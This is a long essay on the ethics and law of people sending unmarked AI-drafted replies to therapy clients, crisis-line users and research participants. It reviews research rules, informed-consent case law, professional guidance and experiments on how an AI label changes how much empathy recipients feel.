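The waiver's wording, "whenever appropriate", leaves an IRB some room to let researchers never tell participants the truth, on the grounds that it would only hurt them. But if researchers think the truth would hurt participants badly, they have good evidence that the study carried more than minimal risk, and it should not have been allowed to start without consent.

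Anonymity also complicates debriefing. Morris cited the lack of email addresses and phone numbers as a protection, but it makes former recipients hard to trace. The crisis trial suggests a way around this, since Koko could reach participants through notifications. In the Zurich case, the moderators published a list of the AI accounts, which left deceived users to check for themselves whether one had replied to them.

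### Newer guidance on AI in research

The American Psychological Association (APA) released a draft of a new ethics code in December 2024, with sections on technology and informed consent. The International Association of Applied Psychology reports that the draft also includes a standard on digital health research and that public comment closed on 19 March 2025. The revision was still under way in August 2026, when a task force was due to discuss the current draft at the APA's convention, according to the APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*. Until a new code takes effect, psychologists must still follow standard 8.07.

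Survey researchers are moving in the same direction. In April 2026, a committee of the American Association for Public Opinion Research proposed changes to the association's code of ethics, partly because of the growing use of AI (AAPOR, 2026). Some of the changes would add or expand duties to disclose.

The Horizons interview and BYU's rules are more directly useful to someone planning a study of AI comfort. BYU warns that studies involving deception generally can't be exempt unless people know in advance that deception will occur, and it expects investigators to show why honest alternatives are inadequate. Neither point is specific to AI, but both already apply to a researcher who wants to send unmarked AI drafts to distressed people.

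### Why a service cannot rely on research rules alone

Whether the Common Rule applies to an activity depends on its purpose. A university that compares AI drafts with human replies to produce generalizable knowledge needs an exemption, consent or a waiver. The rule does not apply to a company that sends the same drafts to the same people every night without studying them, even though the recipients are no better informed. A service could therefore avoid scrutiny by not studying whether its messages help, so being outside the Common Rule does not show that it is acceptable to leave AI involvement undisclosed.

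Research rules also assume that people can decline to take part. A consent form has to state that people who refuse will not lose any benefits they are otherwise entitled to. This is easy to promise in a psychology experiment, where someone who refuses loses very little. A support service can promise it only if it also offers replies written by people.

Standard 8.07 lets psychologists weigh deception against the value of what they may discover. A service that has finished testing cannot justify deception this way, because it is no longer trying to discover anything. It can appeal to the good it does for each recipient, but then it is offering care, and people who receive care are ordinarily entitled to decide for themselves whether the benefit is worth it.

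Finally, under the Common Rule, IRBs should consider the risks of the research itself but not the possible long-range effects of applying its findings, such as effects on public policy. A board could therefore approve a small test of AI drafts without considering how people's trust in volunteers would change if every helpline adopted them, but a service that adopts them permanently has to consider this.

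## What informed consent in counselling requires

A therapist who uses AI to answer a client is providing treatment, so the rules on informed consent apply and research rules do not. Informed consent rests ethically on self-determination, the idea that people decide what others may do to them. In *Henderson v. Milobsky* (1978), a case about dental treatment, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, traced the duty to inform to the "root premise" that patients have a right to decide what happens to their own bodies. Talking therapy rarely involves the body, but clients tell therapists things they may have told nobody else, so they have at least as much reason to want a say in who handles that information.

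### Two standards for what a patient must hear

US states divide about evenly on how much a doctor must disclose. Under the professional standard, which the Kansas Supreme Court set out in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), doctors must tell patients what a reasonable practitioner would tell them in similar circumstances. Under the reasonable-patient standard, what doctors must disclose depends on what the patient needs to know. The best-known source of this standard is the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), about a surgeon who operated on a young man's back without warning him of a risk of paralysis. The court held that doctors must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable person in the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance to" when deciding about treatment.

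The surgeon in *Canterbury* worried that a warning might frighten patients away from operations they needed. The court allowed doctors to stay silent when the information itself would seriously harm the patient, but not merely because the patient might refuse treatment. A therapist who hides AI drafts because the client might object relies on the reason the court rejected.

The professional standard is harder to apply to AI because therapists have had little time to develop a custom. *Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy* (Kuang, Pope and Zhang, 2026) cites a survey in which 71% of mental health practitioners had not brought AI tools into routine care. A court would probably look to professional guidance instead.

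A client may have no legal claim even if her therapist withheld material information she ought to have been told. Patients who sue over consent generally have to show that the undisclosed risk occurred, and that they or a prudent person would have declined the treatment if told. A client who feels betrayed on learning that AI wrote her therapist's messages may struggle to prove either point. Some states also require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures, which excludes talking therapy.

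### Is the author of the words part of the treatment?

Courts usually treat the diagnosis, the proposed treatment, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives as material information. That list does not include who wrote a surgeon's leaflet about recovery, which few patients would care about.

Therapy is different because much of the treatment consists of what the therapist says and the relationship in which they say it. Kuang and colleagues cite decades of research in which that relationship is among the best predictors of how well therapy works, often a better one than the technique used. Researchers usually divide the relationship into agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and an emotional bond. An AI-written reply can fit the agreed goals and tasks, but the client forms the bond partly through sentences that she takes to be her therapist's response to her. A work group of the Society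 for the Advancement of Psychotherapy observed in 2026 that even a model with a full transcript of the sessions has no stake in how the patient fares afterwards.

Therapists often give clients material they did not write, such as worksheets, breathing exercises and standard questionnaires, and clients don't expect otherwise. A reasonable client would probably care little whether AI drafted "Write down what time you wake up", since the instruction is equally useful whoever wrote it. The same client would probably care a good deal if AI drafted "I kept thinking about what you told me about your brother", because that is a statement about the therapist and its value depends on its being true. The amount of AI drafting also matters. One AI-drafted phrase in a year of messages is unlikely to affect anyone's decision to continue, but a client who learned that AI drafted most of the messages might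 well reconsider.

Informed consent also requires telling the client about the alternatives. A therapist can easily go back to writing his own replies, but a client cannot ask for that if she doesn't know he has stopped.

### Why existing law often does not compel disclosure

In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen gave the most detailed account of how US law might treat AI that advises doctors. He imagines a doctor who recommends prostate surgery without mentioning that a machine-learning system recommended it first, and concludes that courts would generally not hold the doctor liable. His main reason is that AI advice is like the half-remembered lectures that doctors draw on but never mention, a comparison Hatherley later borrowed.

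Cohen then looks for analogies that might lead to the opposite result. Suppose a doctor chose a drug by consulting a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Any reasonable patient would want to know. An AI system that nobody can explain might look similar, but doctors also prescribe aspirin without explaining its mechanism, and patients accept it because there is good reason to think it works. Cohen suggests that a rule based on this difference would require disclosure only where there is no good evidence that the tool works. Under that rule, a therapist who uses a general-purpose chatbot would have a weaker case for not disclosing it than a radiologist with a tested diagnostic tool, because the therapist usually has no evidence of how the chatbot's replies affect clients like his.

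Cohen thinks a claim is more plausible in a few situations, such as when the patient asks whether the doctor relied on AI and the doctor falsely says no. Some courts have held doctors liable for misstating their experience in answer to a patient's question, though at least one has rejected such a claim and suggested that the patient sue for fraud. Cohen adds that few patients will know to ask. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, gave a similar account in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), saying that there is still little case law and in most cases no clear duty to disclose unless the patient asks.

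A second possibility comes from cases in which someone other than the expected doctor performed the treatment. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a patient said he had asked for Dr Pirozzi to remove his kidney stones. Two of Pirozzi's colleagues operated while he was off duty, because the practice assigned surgeons just before each operation and did not tell patients. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a patient has a right to know who will operate. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), Oklahoma's Supreme Court required a surgeon to get consent before using a non-doctor for significant parts of an operation when this increased the patient's risk of injury.

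Cohen doubts that these decisions extend to AI that helps a doctor choose a treatment, since both concern people who carried out a treatment. He finds the analogy stronger when the doctor adopts the AI's output automatically. He also mentions AI that a hospital adopts to save money rather than to improve care, because courts have sometimes required doctors to disclose financial interests that might affect their judgement.

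*Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent* (Cohen and Slottje, 2024) discusses the uncertainty in existing law and proposes relying on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose together.

### A client's message in a chatbot

Suppose a client writes to her therapist between sessions that she walked out of her father's funeral and has hardly slept since. The therapist is busy. He pastes her message into a chatbot, changes one word of the reply and sends it under his name. (Clients have caught therapists doing much the same.)

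Cohen's general rule is of little help to the therapist, because the AI did more than inform his judgement. In an exchange of messages, sending the reply is carrying out the treatment, so the case is closer to *Perna* than to that of a doctor who remembers a lecture. The therapist can object that Pirozzi was absent, whereas he read the reply, approved it and remains responsible for it. That makes the chatbot more like a trainee surgeon working under supervision. The New Jersey court accepted that arrangement only with the patient's consent, so even the comparison most favourable to the therapist requires him to ask for consent.

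If the therapist had instead asked the chatbot how grief can show itself after a funeral, thought about the answer and written to the client himself, Cohen's general rule would easily apply, because the AI would have been one source among several. If the therapist used AI drafts mainly to take on twice as many clients, Cohen's point about cost would be relevant, although he concedes that courts have not been very receptive to claims about financial incentives.

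Mello, Char and Xu published a framework in *JAMA* in 2025 that concerns ethics more than liability. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) explains that it covers tools with human oversight, which fits a therapist who approves each AI draft. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, its two factors are the risk of physical harm from the tool and how far patients can act on what they learn. Mello and colleagues do not favour disclosing every tool, because a long list could overwhelm patients and erode their trust.

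The funeral reply scores low on the first factor because a clumsy message is unlikely to injure a grieving woman, though the same carelessness with a suicidal client could be fatal. It scores high on the second because she can ask her therapist to write his replies himself or find another therapist. A hospital with dozens of AI tools could overwhelm patients by explaining them all, but a therapist with one or two can explain them in a minute.

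However, physical harm is a poor measure for therapy. The more likely harm is that the client discovers the truth and stops confiding in anybody, which would carry little weight under the first factor. A version of the framework for counselling should include harm to the client's trust and mental health. Both factors would then favour telling her.

### Where the client's words go

The therapist also sent a named or recognisable person's account of her father's death to an outside company when he pasted the message into the chatbot. Sharing it needs its own justification, even if he deleted the chatbot's draft and wrote the reply himself.

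*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, a 2026 article, distinguishes between who receives a patient's health information and which tools a clinician thinks with. Patients have strong claims over the first, but it is less clear that they may dictate the second. A client therefore has a stronger case for keeping their messages out of a language model than for stopping the counsellor from using one to think about them.

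The privacy risk depends on the tool. *Ethical Considerations in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice*, from the American Board of Professional Psychology, warns that a model exposed to private health information may reveal it to another user. A service that has contracted to protect patient data and does not train its models on it is much safer than a personal account with a consumer chatbot. Many consumer tools lack protections equivalent to those required by US health privacy law. One therapist interviewed by Kuang and colleagues trusted a note-taking tool because he could delete the transcripts, and said he would stop trusting it if the company removed that option. Others avoided the problem by typing generic prompts, such as a request for a note about a client struggling in her marriage.

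Removing the client's name may not hide her identity, since a funeral, a family quarrel and a date can together identify someone in a small town. The therapist cannot take the text back once he has pasted it into an AI tool, so he must ask her first. Her consent would not make an insecure tool acceptable. Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London similarly argue that, for medical AI generally, consent is no substitute for rigorous standards of safety and effectiveness.

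A therapist could solve the confidentiality problem by running a model on his own computer, but the client would still not know whether he or the model had written to her.

### What the professional bodies ask for

Standard 10.01 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to tell therapy clients, as early as feasible, about the nature and expected course of therapy, the fees, the involvement of third parties and the limits of confidentiality. They must also give clients a chance to ask questions. The standard does not mention AI, but a company that receives a client's messages is plausibly a third party, and sending them to it is relevant to confidentiality.

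Under a further clause, when a treatment has no generally recognised techniques, the psychologist must explain that it is still developing, what its risks and alternatives are, and that taking part is voluntary. Therapy by AI-drafted message arguably fits that description. Another clause requires a trainee whose supervisor is legally responsible for the treatment to tell the client so and name the supervisor. Experienced therapists need not tell clients about every colleague they consult, but the trainee clause shows that the profession already accepts that clients should know some facts about who else is involved in their treatment.

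Psychologists cannot assume that a use of AI is ethical because the code does not mention it. The American Psychological Association's (APA) 2024 draft revision includes a reminder that conduct may be unethical even if no standard mentions it. The APA also issued guidance on AI in 2025. The blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care summarises that guidance as a duty to put patient safety first, protect privacy, promote equity and stay competent. APA's *Companion Checklist* (2026), for psychologists choosing an AI tool, includes a question about whether the tool comes with guidance on obtaining informed consent or a sample form, or requires the provider to confirm that the patient has consented. The checklist is a preliminary guide and is not binding.

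US counselling bodies are more direct. *I Don't Trust AI*, a study of college counselling clients, reports that three national organisations, including the American Counseling Association, tell counsellors to disclose their use of AI and obtain consent. The association's *Recommendations for Client Use and Caution of Artificial Intelligence* is written for clients and says that counsellors are responsible for explaining AI.

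In the UK, the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) introduced its *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions 2026* (2026) on 1 November 2026. According to the framework, BACP's conduct panels use it when they consider complaints against members. BACP's plainest advice on AI is in the training slides for *A good practice guide*, which tell therapists not to use AI in therapeutic contexts without "training, insurance and informed client consent". The slides also warn that what is said at a BACP event is not necessarily correct, so this is advice and not a rule. BACP's recorded talk *Ethics and the use of artificial intelligence* calls for "active consent" because a client's story might be stored somewhere the client doesn't know about. Several UK counselling organisations have also signed a shared charter. Its text in NCPS's *AI coalition commitment* says that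 AI use should be "transparent, reasonable, and open to scrutiny". Secret AI drafts would be hard to reconcile with this principle, but the charter leaves the details to each organisation.

Most of this guidance doesn't specify how much detail a client should get. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy*, a 2026 proposal for therapists, recommends that they disclose their own material uses of AI "in specific terms". Under that standard, a therapist would say "I sometimes use an AI program to draft my messages to you, and I read them before I send them" rather than "I use digital tools in my practice". A few US states now also regulate AI in therapy by statute.

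### What clients and clinicians say matters

Guidance sets out what professional bodies think clients should be told. Whether AI involvement would matter to clients themselves is partly a question of fact, and Cohen suggested testing it by describing care with and without AI and asking people whether they would accept it. Mello and colleagues cite surveys that come close to this test. Some 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be told. But those answers concern doctors in general, and people may want to know about AI use without changing a decision because of it.

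*I Don’t Trust AI* is more directly relevant but much smaller. Daniel Bates and colleagues at Truman State University in Missouri collected written answers from 14 students at one Midwestern university. The students were aged 18 to 23 and had received counselling within the previous five years. The online survey took 15 to 20 minutes, and the researchers could not ask follow-up questions. Participants consistently wanted to know about any AI in their counselling. The researchers report that this could decide whether some participants stayed, but the paper quotes only one who said outright that she would leave. Many were happy for AI to handle scheduling and invoices. About half were open to wider use if research and safeguards supported it, while the rest described being afraid.

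Fourteen volunteers cannot show how many clients would leave, and people often do less than they say they would. But the study does show that someone could reasonably regard AI's involvement as decisive, which is relevant to a reasonable-person legal test.

In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), men with prostate problems had different views on being told about diagnostic AI. Some saw it as the doctor's own business. One of them compared the doctor to a plumber and said, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another patient preferred to know that AI had influenced his doctor's opinion. But the students were talking about a service in which the human is much of what they came for, so they seem unlikely to see AI as only the counsellor's business.

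In *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship*, Weir, Stroud and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors from one US academic health system. The doctors mostly favoured openness about AI, which they called important for trust, but expected to decide for themselves when and how to tell each patient. Some would avoid the words "artificial intelligence" with a patient who had a history of paranoia. The interviews covered invented cases, such as a tool that estimates suicide risk and a chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, but none in which AI drafted the doctor's own messages.

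Using gentler words with a frightened patient is good practice, provided they are still accurate. Withholding the fact that AI is involved is riskier, because a patient prone to suspicion who later finds out will have learned that a suspicion was correct. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (2026) criticises the wider habit of refusing disclosure for fear of harm, and argues that patients' stated wish to know should outweigh hypothetical concerns.

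The 18 US psychotherapists whom Kuang and colleagues interviewed in early 2025 used AI mainly for notes, worksheets, treatment-plan wording and brainstorming. None listed answering clients as a use. Several would not use AI for tasks central to their role, and one who recorded sessions for AI notes described getting clients' consent first. Therapists who volunteer for an hour's interview about AI may be more careful than others, so these interviews are weak evidence of how common undisclosed drafting is. They do suggest that a therapist who pasted in the funeral message would be going beyond what many of his colleagues consider acceptable.

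### Helpers who are not clinicians

A licensed counsellor and a trained volunteer on the same crisis line may approve the same AI draft, and the person who receives it may not know which of them sent it. The counsellor's professional code probably requires disclosing the AI's involvement. The volunteer usually has no such code, and a court would be unlikely to treat a few supportive texts as medical treatment that needs informed consent.

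A volunteer who belongs to BACP may have professional duties when answering texts for a helpline, because BACP's framework covers members who use counselling skills in their work. For other volunteers, the nearest legal substitutes are privacy law and the rules against misleading the public. The latter apply to what an organisation promises, so a service that advertises "real people" and sends AI drafts may face more legal risk than one that promises nothing. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive business practices generally does not extend to genuine charities, so a nonprofit such as Koko would answer mainly to state law.

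The moral reason for consent does not depend on a licence. Someone who writes to a stranger about wanting to die has as much interest in deciding who reads and answers as someone who pays a therapist, and often less chance to ask. The *Canterbury* test can be applied here as a moral standard, without the legal liability: would the AI's role matter to a reasonable person in the recipient's position when deciding whether to write or what to reveal? On a service that offers human company, the answer is usually yes.

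Leaving that judgement to each volunteer would be unfair, because volunteers may have had only a few hours' training and did not choose the software. The operator knows what the tool does, where the text goes and what recipients have been led to expect. Mello and colleagues want health organisations to be open about their use of AI and to involve patients in governing it, even where clinicians don't have to mention a particular tool. A helpline could do the same by publishing what its AI does and asking former callers to help decide when it may be used. Even then, a person in crisis might not know that a message began as an AI draft, so the operator would still have to decide whether to tell them.

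## How knowing that AI wrote a message changes felt empathy

The case for leaving AI drafts unmarked depends partly on how much comfort recipients lose when they learn that AI wrote a message.

In many short experiments, psychologists have found that people tend to rate comforting text from AI as more empathic than text from humans, a result that Desmond Ong calls the "AI advantage" in the Association for Psychological Science article. They have also found that people tend to rate the same text lower when they believe AI wrote it, which is the label penalty.

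### Separating the author from the label

If people prefer a volunteer's reply to a chatbot's when both are honestly labelled, the volunteer might have written a better reply, or people might dislike the idea of comfort from a machine. To tell these explanations apart, researchers vary who writes the reply and, separately, who participants think wrote it. Each of the four combinations resembles a situation that can arise on a support service.

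| | Recipient believes a person wrote it | Recipient believes AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote it | Undisclosed AI on a service that promises people | AI text with an accurate label |
| A person wrote it | Ordinary peer support | A helper whom the recipient mistakes for a bot |

In the first row, the words are the same and only the recipient's belief about who wrote them differs. The gap between the two cells is therefore how much felt empathy drops when recipients are truthfully told that an AI wrote the reply.

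Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) used this design in *AI can help people feel heard*. Participants described a complicated situation they were facing and received a reply from a person or from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. A label, sometimes false, named the author as a human or an AI. Participants then rated how heard and understood they felt, how accurate the reply was, and how connected they felt to its sender. AI replies scored higher than human replies on every measure, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. These two effects roughly cancelled out when the labels were accurate, so AI and human replies made people feel equally heard.

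That result limits the case for not disclosing AI involvement. In this experiment, recipients who knew that AI had written the reply felt as heard as those who received a person's own words. Labelled AI text did worse only than AI text that recipients wrongly believed a person had written, so the label removed only the extra comfort that came from that false belief.

AI's advantage has some fairly ordinary explanations. In a follow-up by Yin and colleagues, outside raters found that AI kept to emotional support, while people were more likely to add practical suggestions. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* sorts empathic language into ten tactics, including validating feelings and paraphrasing the other person, and proposes that language models have learned a popular template and use it consistently.

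### The same words under two labels

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on the label penalty. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described emotional situations from their own lives and received replies written by AI. The researchers told some that a person had written the reply and others that AI had. Those who believed a person had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The penalty persisted when the researchers changed the length of the replies, the delay before they arrived and the language model that wrote them.

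In one of the nine studies, researchers told each of 725 participants that they were paired with either an AI or another participant. Participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while their supposed partner composed an answer. Everyone then read an AI reply to their own story. Those who believed a person had written the reply rated its empathy 0.34 standard deviations higher on average (Cohen's d), a modest gap. If ratings followed a bell curve, about 63% of them would have rated the reply above the average for the group told it came from an AI.

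In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Dora Zhao of Stanford repeated this study for a class in late 2025, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-4. Zhao recruited 348 people and analysed 272, after excluding 66 who failed an attention check and a few whose exchanges had gone wrong. Participants liked the reply a little less when they thought AI had written it, and this difference was somewhat larger than in the original study (d = 0.47). Both groups still gave average ratings above eight out of ten.

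Labelling a message as AI-written affects some parts of empathy more than others. Researchers commonly distinguish understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and caring enough to want to help. Rubin and colleagues found that the label reduced felt empathy mainly for replies that emphasised sharing and care. In Zhao's replication, the label's effect on perceived understanding was too small to distinguish from chance, but its effects on perceived sharing and care were clear. This makes sense because a sentence can show an accurate grasp of someone's situation whoever wrote it, but "my heart aches for you" depends on the writer having feelings. The label might therefore make a reply that summarises a problem well only slightly less comforting, and have a larger effect on one that professes sorrow.

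Rubin and colleagues found that participants who had been promised a human reply felt less empathy and support the more strongly they suspected that AI had helped write it. This may be the most relevant finding in the nine studies for co-written messages, because nobody had told these participants about an AI. But the researchers did not assign the suspicion at random, so participants may have suspected AI because the reply felt cold, rather than the other way around. Zhao found a similar but weaker tendency, which chance could explain (p = 0.28). She suggests that her sample was too small, or that people now mind AI help less when they believe the message still comes from a person.

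### Judging advice meant for someone else

Other researchers have found a smaller penalty, or no statistically significant one. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to judge advice to a friend facing a break-up. GPT-4 wrote half of the 100 texts and people wrote the rest. In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that a human had written the advice, that AI had written it, or nothing about its author. Participants rated the advice's quality and three aspects of its empathy on five-point scales.

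AI's advice was rated higher than human advice on quality, understanding and motivation to help, regardless of the label. The label had no statistically significant effect on any measure, but the researchers had set a strict threshold of p < 0.01, and the effect on quality (p = 0.038) would have been significant at the more usual 0.05. On all four measures, and for both human and AI texts, average ratings were also lower under the AI label than under the human label, usually by about a tenth of a point. These results suggest a small penalty for the AI label rather than none.

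In all the same comparisons, the unlabelled group's ratings were closer to the human-label group's than to the AI-label group's. The differences are too small to be strong evidence, but they fit the idea that readers who aren't told who wrote a text respond as if a person did. If so, leaving a reply unlabelled affects felt empathy in much the same way as saying that a human wrote it.

Of the 931 people who started the first experiment, 288 could not correctly recall the author label despite several reminders, so the researchers excluded them. In a second experiment, with 500 people in the final sample, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added a picture of a person or a robot. The AI label then lowered ratings of quality (d = 0.26) and emotional sharing (d = 0.21), though its effects on the other two measures still missed the threshold. A service's discreet label may reduce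 comfort only a little partly because many people don't take it in, and those people have not really been told that AI was involved.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) also used readers who were not in trouble themselves. Across four experiments, 556 participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. In the third experiment, the human replies came from volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate even when they knew which replies came from AI.

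Readers still rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones when they knew which were which, but the labels cut AI's lead by more than half. On a five-point scale, its lead over ordinary people chosen for their good replies fell from 0.65 points without labels to 0.27 with them, and its lead over crisis volunteers fell from 0.83 to 0.38. When readers had to pick the better reply, they chose AI over the crisis volunteers 74% of the time without labels and 62% with them. The comparison with the volunteers is limited because only five of them wrote replies, and they were trained for telephone calls, where tone of voice matters a lot.

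Onlookers may penalize AI less than people seeking comfort for themselves, who have a personal stake in whether anyone cared. The weakest penalties do come from Festor's onlookers, and the clearest ones from Rubin's and Zhao's participants, who read replies to their own stories. But being an onlooker does not remove the penalty. Ovsyannikova's onlookers marked AI down substantially. Festor and colleagues also cite an experiment by Osborne and Bailey in which readers liked ChatGPT's general advice on travel, money and relationships less once they knew its source. In another study, which PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes, 84 graduate students in clinical psychology rated AI's therapy text higher for empathy until they learned where it came from.

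How noticeable the label is may matter as much. Ovsyannikova's participants saw a human reply and an AI reply side by side, which invites comparison, and Rubin's spent a minute waiting for a partner they took to be one or the other. Festor's participants read five texts under a single label. The choice of texts may also have mattered, because Festor's team used the 50 AI texts that earlier readers had judged most human, which may have given people less reason to think worse of them because of the label. To settle the question, researchers would need to show the same labelled reply both to the person whose trouble it answers and to an onlooker.

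Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and Perry combined recent results in *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, which accompanies their review *AI-Generated Empathy*. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* gives their pooled estimate of the AI advantage as d = 0.55, a medium-sized effect. Subtracting a label penalty of 0.3 or 0.4 from this estimate does not show that labelled AI still beats a human, because the penalty was measured among recipients. The most common method in the 23 studies was to have outside raters judge replies to invented situations, according to APS Observer's *Teaching*, a column on the review. When Yin's team measured both effects in the same recipients, the label penalty cancelled out the AI advantage.

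### Letting people choose their supporter

In all these experiments, the researchers decided whether a person or an AI would answer. On a real service, people often make that choice themselves, and Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) studied it in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*.

In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply that really came from that source. Participants picked the human deck 57% to 62% of the time, but they rated the AI replies as more empathic and said those replies made them feel more heard.

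The size of AI's lead depended heavily on who wrote the human replies. When undergraduate research assistants wrote them, AI led by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. When the replies came from crisis responders and from people judges had picked for their skill, the lead fell to about 0.2. A service that compares AI drafts with replies from its least practised volunteers will therefore see a larger AI lead than it would against skilled responders.

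The fourth study came closer to real support. In it, 148 people each described six good and bad situations from their own lives. For each situation, they chose whether they wanted a reply from a human or an AI, knowing they would receive real replies to two of the six. They chose a human 58% of the time. Most returned some hours later to read their replies. The 119 people who received one reply from a human and one from an AI rated the AI replies about a quarter of a point higher for empathy and for feeling heard.

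Participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than humans did, which challenges Anat Perry's argument that people value empathy because it takes effort to give. Wenger and colleagues did find that effort matters to recipients, and more so when a human wrote the reply. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with one extra point of empathy for human replies and about 0.6 for AI replies. But people saw little effort in the average human reply. They may have treated a long, detailed answer as a sign of hard work without considering that it took the machine no effort, or they may have answered the effort question as if the AI were a person. Either way, the evidence supports Perry's claim that recipients look for effort but weakens the assumption that they can recognise it.

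People in these studies rated an AI reply only after choosing to receive one, so the ratings come from occasions when they were open to it. Yaoxi Shi and colleagues removed this limitation in two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation, so many people got the partner they had not asked for. The final analysis covered 944 people.

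People who had asked for AI and got it were the most satisfied. They rated the conversation 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who had asked for AI and got a human, and 1.3 points higher than people who had asked for a human and got one. People who had asked for a human but got the AI were slightly more satisfied than those with human partners, but did not find their partner more empathic. When the researchers scored the conversations with a language model, the AI was equally empathic towards people who had asked for it and people who hadn't, so the difference was in how people experienced it.

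Most of Wenger's participants chose a human over AI, whereas 63% to 76% of Shi's chose AI. Shi's team suggests that people fear being judged more in a live conversation with a stranger than when they receive a single written reply. Their participants who chose AI expected it to be far less judgmental than a person. Those who chose a human expected no such difference, and thought a person would give much better emotional support. A service cannot tell from these averages what a particular recipient would prefer.

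One conversation changed people's later preferences. Among those assigned to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. A further study with OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would take personal issues to an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would take them to a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Participants could pick both. Preferences hardly changed among those asked to discuss impersonal topics. The final group was less than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who kept chatting daily for a month may have liked it more than those who dropped out.

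Everyone in Shi's experiments knew whom they were talking to, so the results don't directly measure the effect of concealment. Neither Shi nor Wenger tested people who asked for a human and unknowingly got AI. The closest cases are the participants in Yin's and Rubin's studies who read AI text labeled as human. They felt more empathy from it than people who knew AI had written it.

But hiding AI's role in a draft could also change what people expect of volunteers. In Shi's study, participants who asked for a human and got one found the stranger less supportive than they had expected. A recipient who unknowingly receives polished AI drafts would avoid that disappointment, but might credit volunteers in general with the quality of the drafts and expect the same from the next volunteer, who writes without AI. This is a guess, and none of these experiments tested it, but it follows from the finding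 that people's experience of support affects their next choice.

### When people would rather tell a machine

An AI label can help as well as hurt. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies, with 3,341 participants, of support after small slights such as a rude remark. In the first two, participants had a simulated exchange and believed that the support came from either an AI or a human. Those who believed it came from an AI worried less about what their supporter thought of them, and less worry was associated with better well-being. The result held whether the supposed human was a coworker or a stranger, and a third study reproduced it in real conversations.

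In the later studies, people expected little empathy from AI, found more than they expected, and so rated its support as more effective. The two researchers acknowledge that this advantage may fade as people get used to capable chatbots and expect more from them.

These findings are compatible with the label penalty because they concern different outcomes. Someone can feel less cared for by a machine and still feel better afterwards because they weren't embarrassed. In Rubin's results, however, people who believed a human had written the message also felt more positive. The kind of trouble may explain the difference. A person who has been humiliated at work may value an audience that cannot look down on them, while someone who is grieving may want to know that another person is sorry. Raveendhran and Foulk tested only minor upsets among employed US adults and measured the effects immediately,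 so they make no claim about serious distress.

A service whose volunteers co-write messages with AI cannot honestly offer the comfort of confiding without a human reading. A label that mentions only AI might lead someone to confess things they would hide from a person, unaware that a volunteer is reading every word. The recipient needs to be told about the human as well as the AI.

### Labels on co-written messages

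Most of the experiments compare "a human wrote this" with "AI wrote this", but the label Koko says it used on its messages described a collaboration. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, by Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), tests a mixed label directly, though for medical advice rather than comfort. In its first study, 1,050 people read advice labelled "human", "AI" or "human + AI". They rated the advice as less empathic under the AI label than under the human one (d = 0.27), and the drop for the mixed label was almost identical (d = 0.26). Reliability ratings fell by similar amounts, while ratings of how easy the advice was to understand did not change. A second study found the same pattern.

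Adding a human to the label recovered none of the lost empathy. Readers may have assumed that the AI did the real work, or the mention of AI alone may have put them off. The finding suggests that services can't count on a word like "collaboration" to soften the effect.

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 399 participants in total. Participants read scenarios in which someone sent the same message with or without a sign that AI had assisted. The sign of AI help made senders seem less warm when the message was an apology or a thank-you, and less cold when it was a boast or an accusation.

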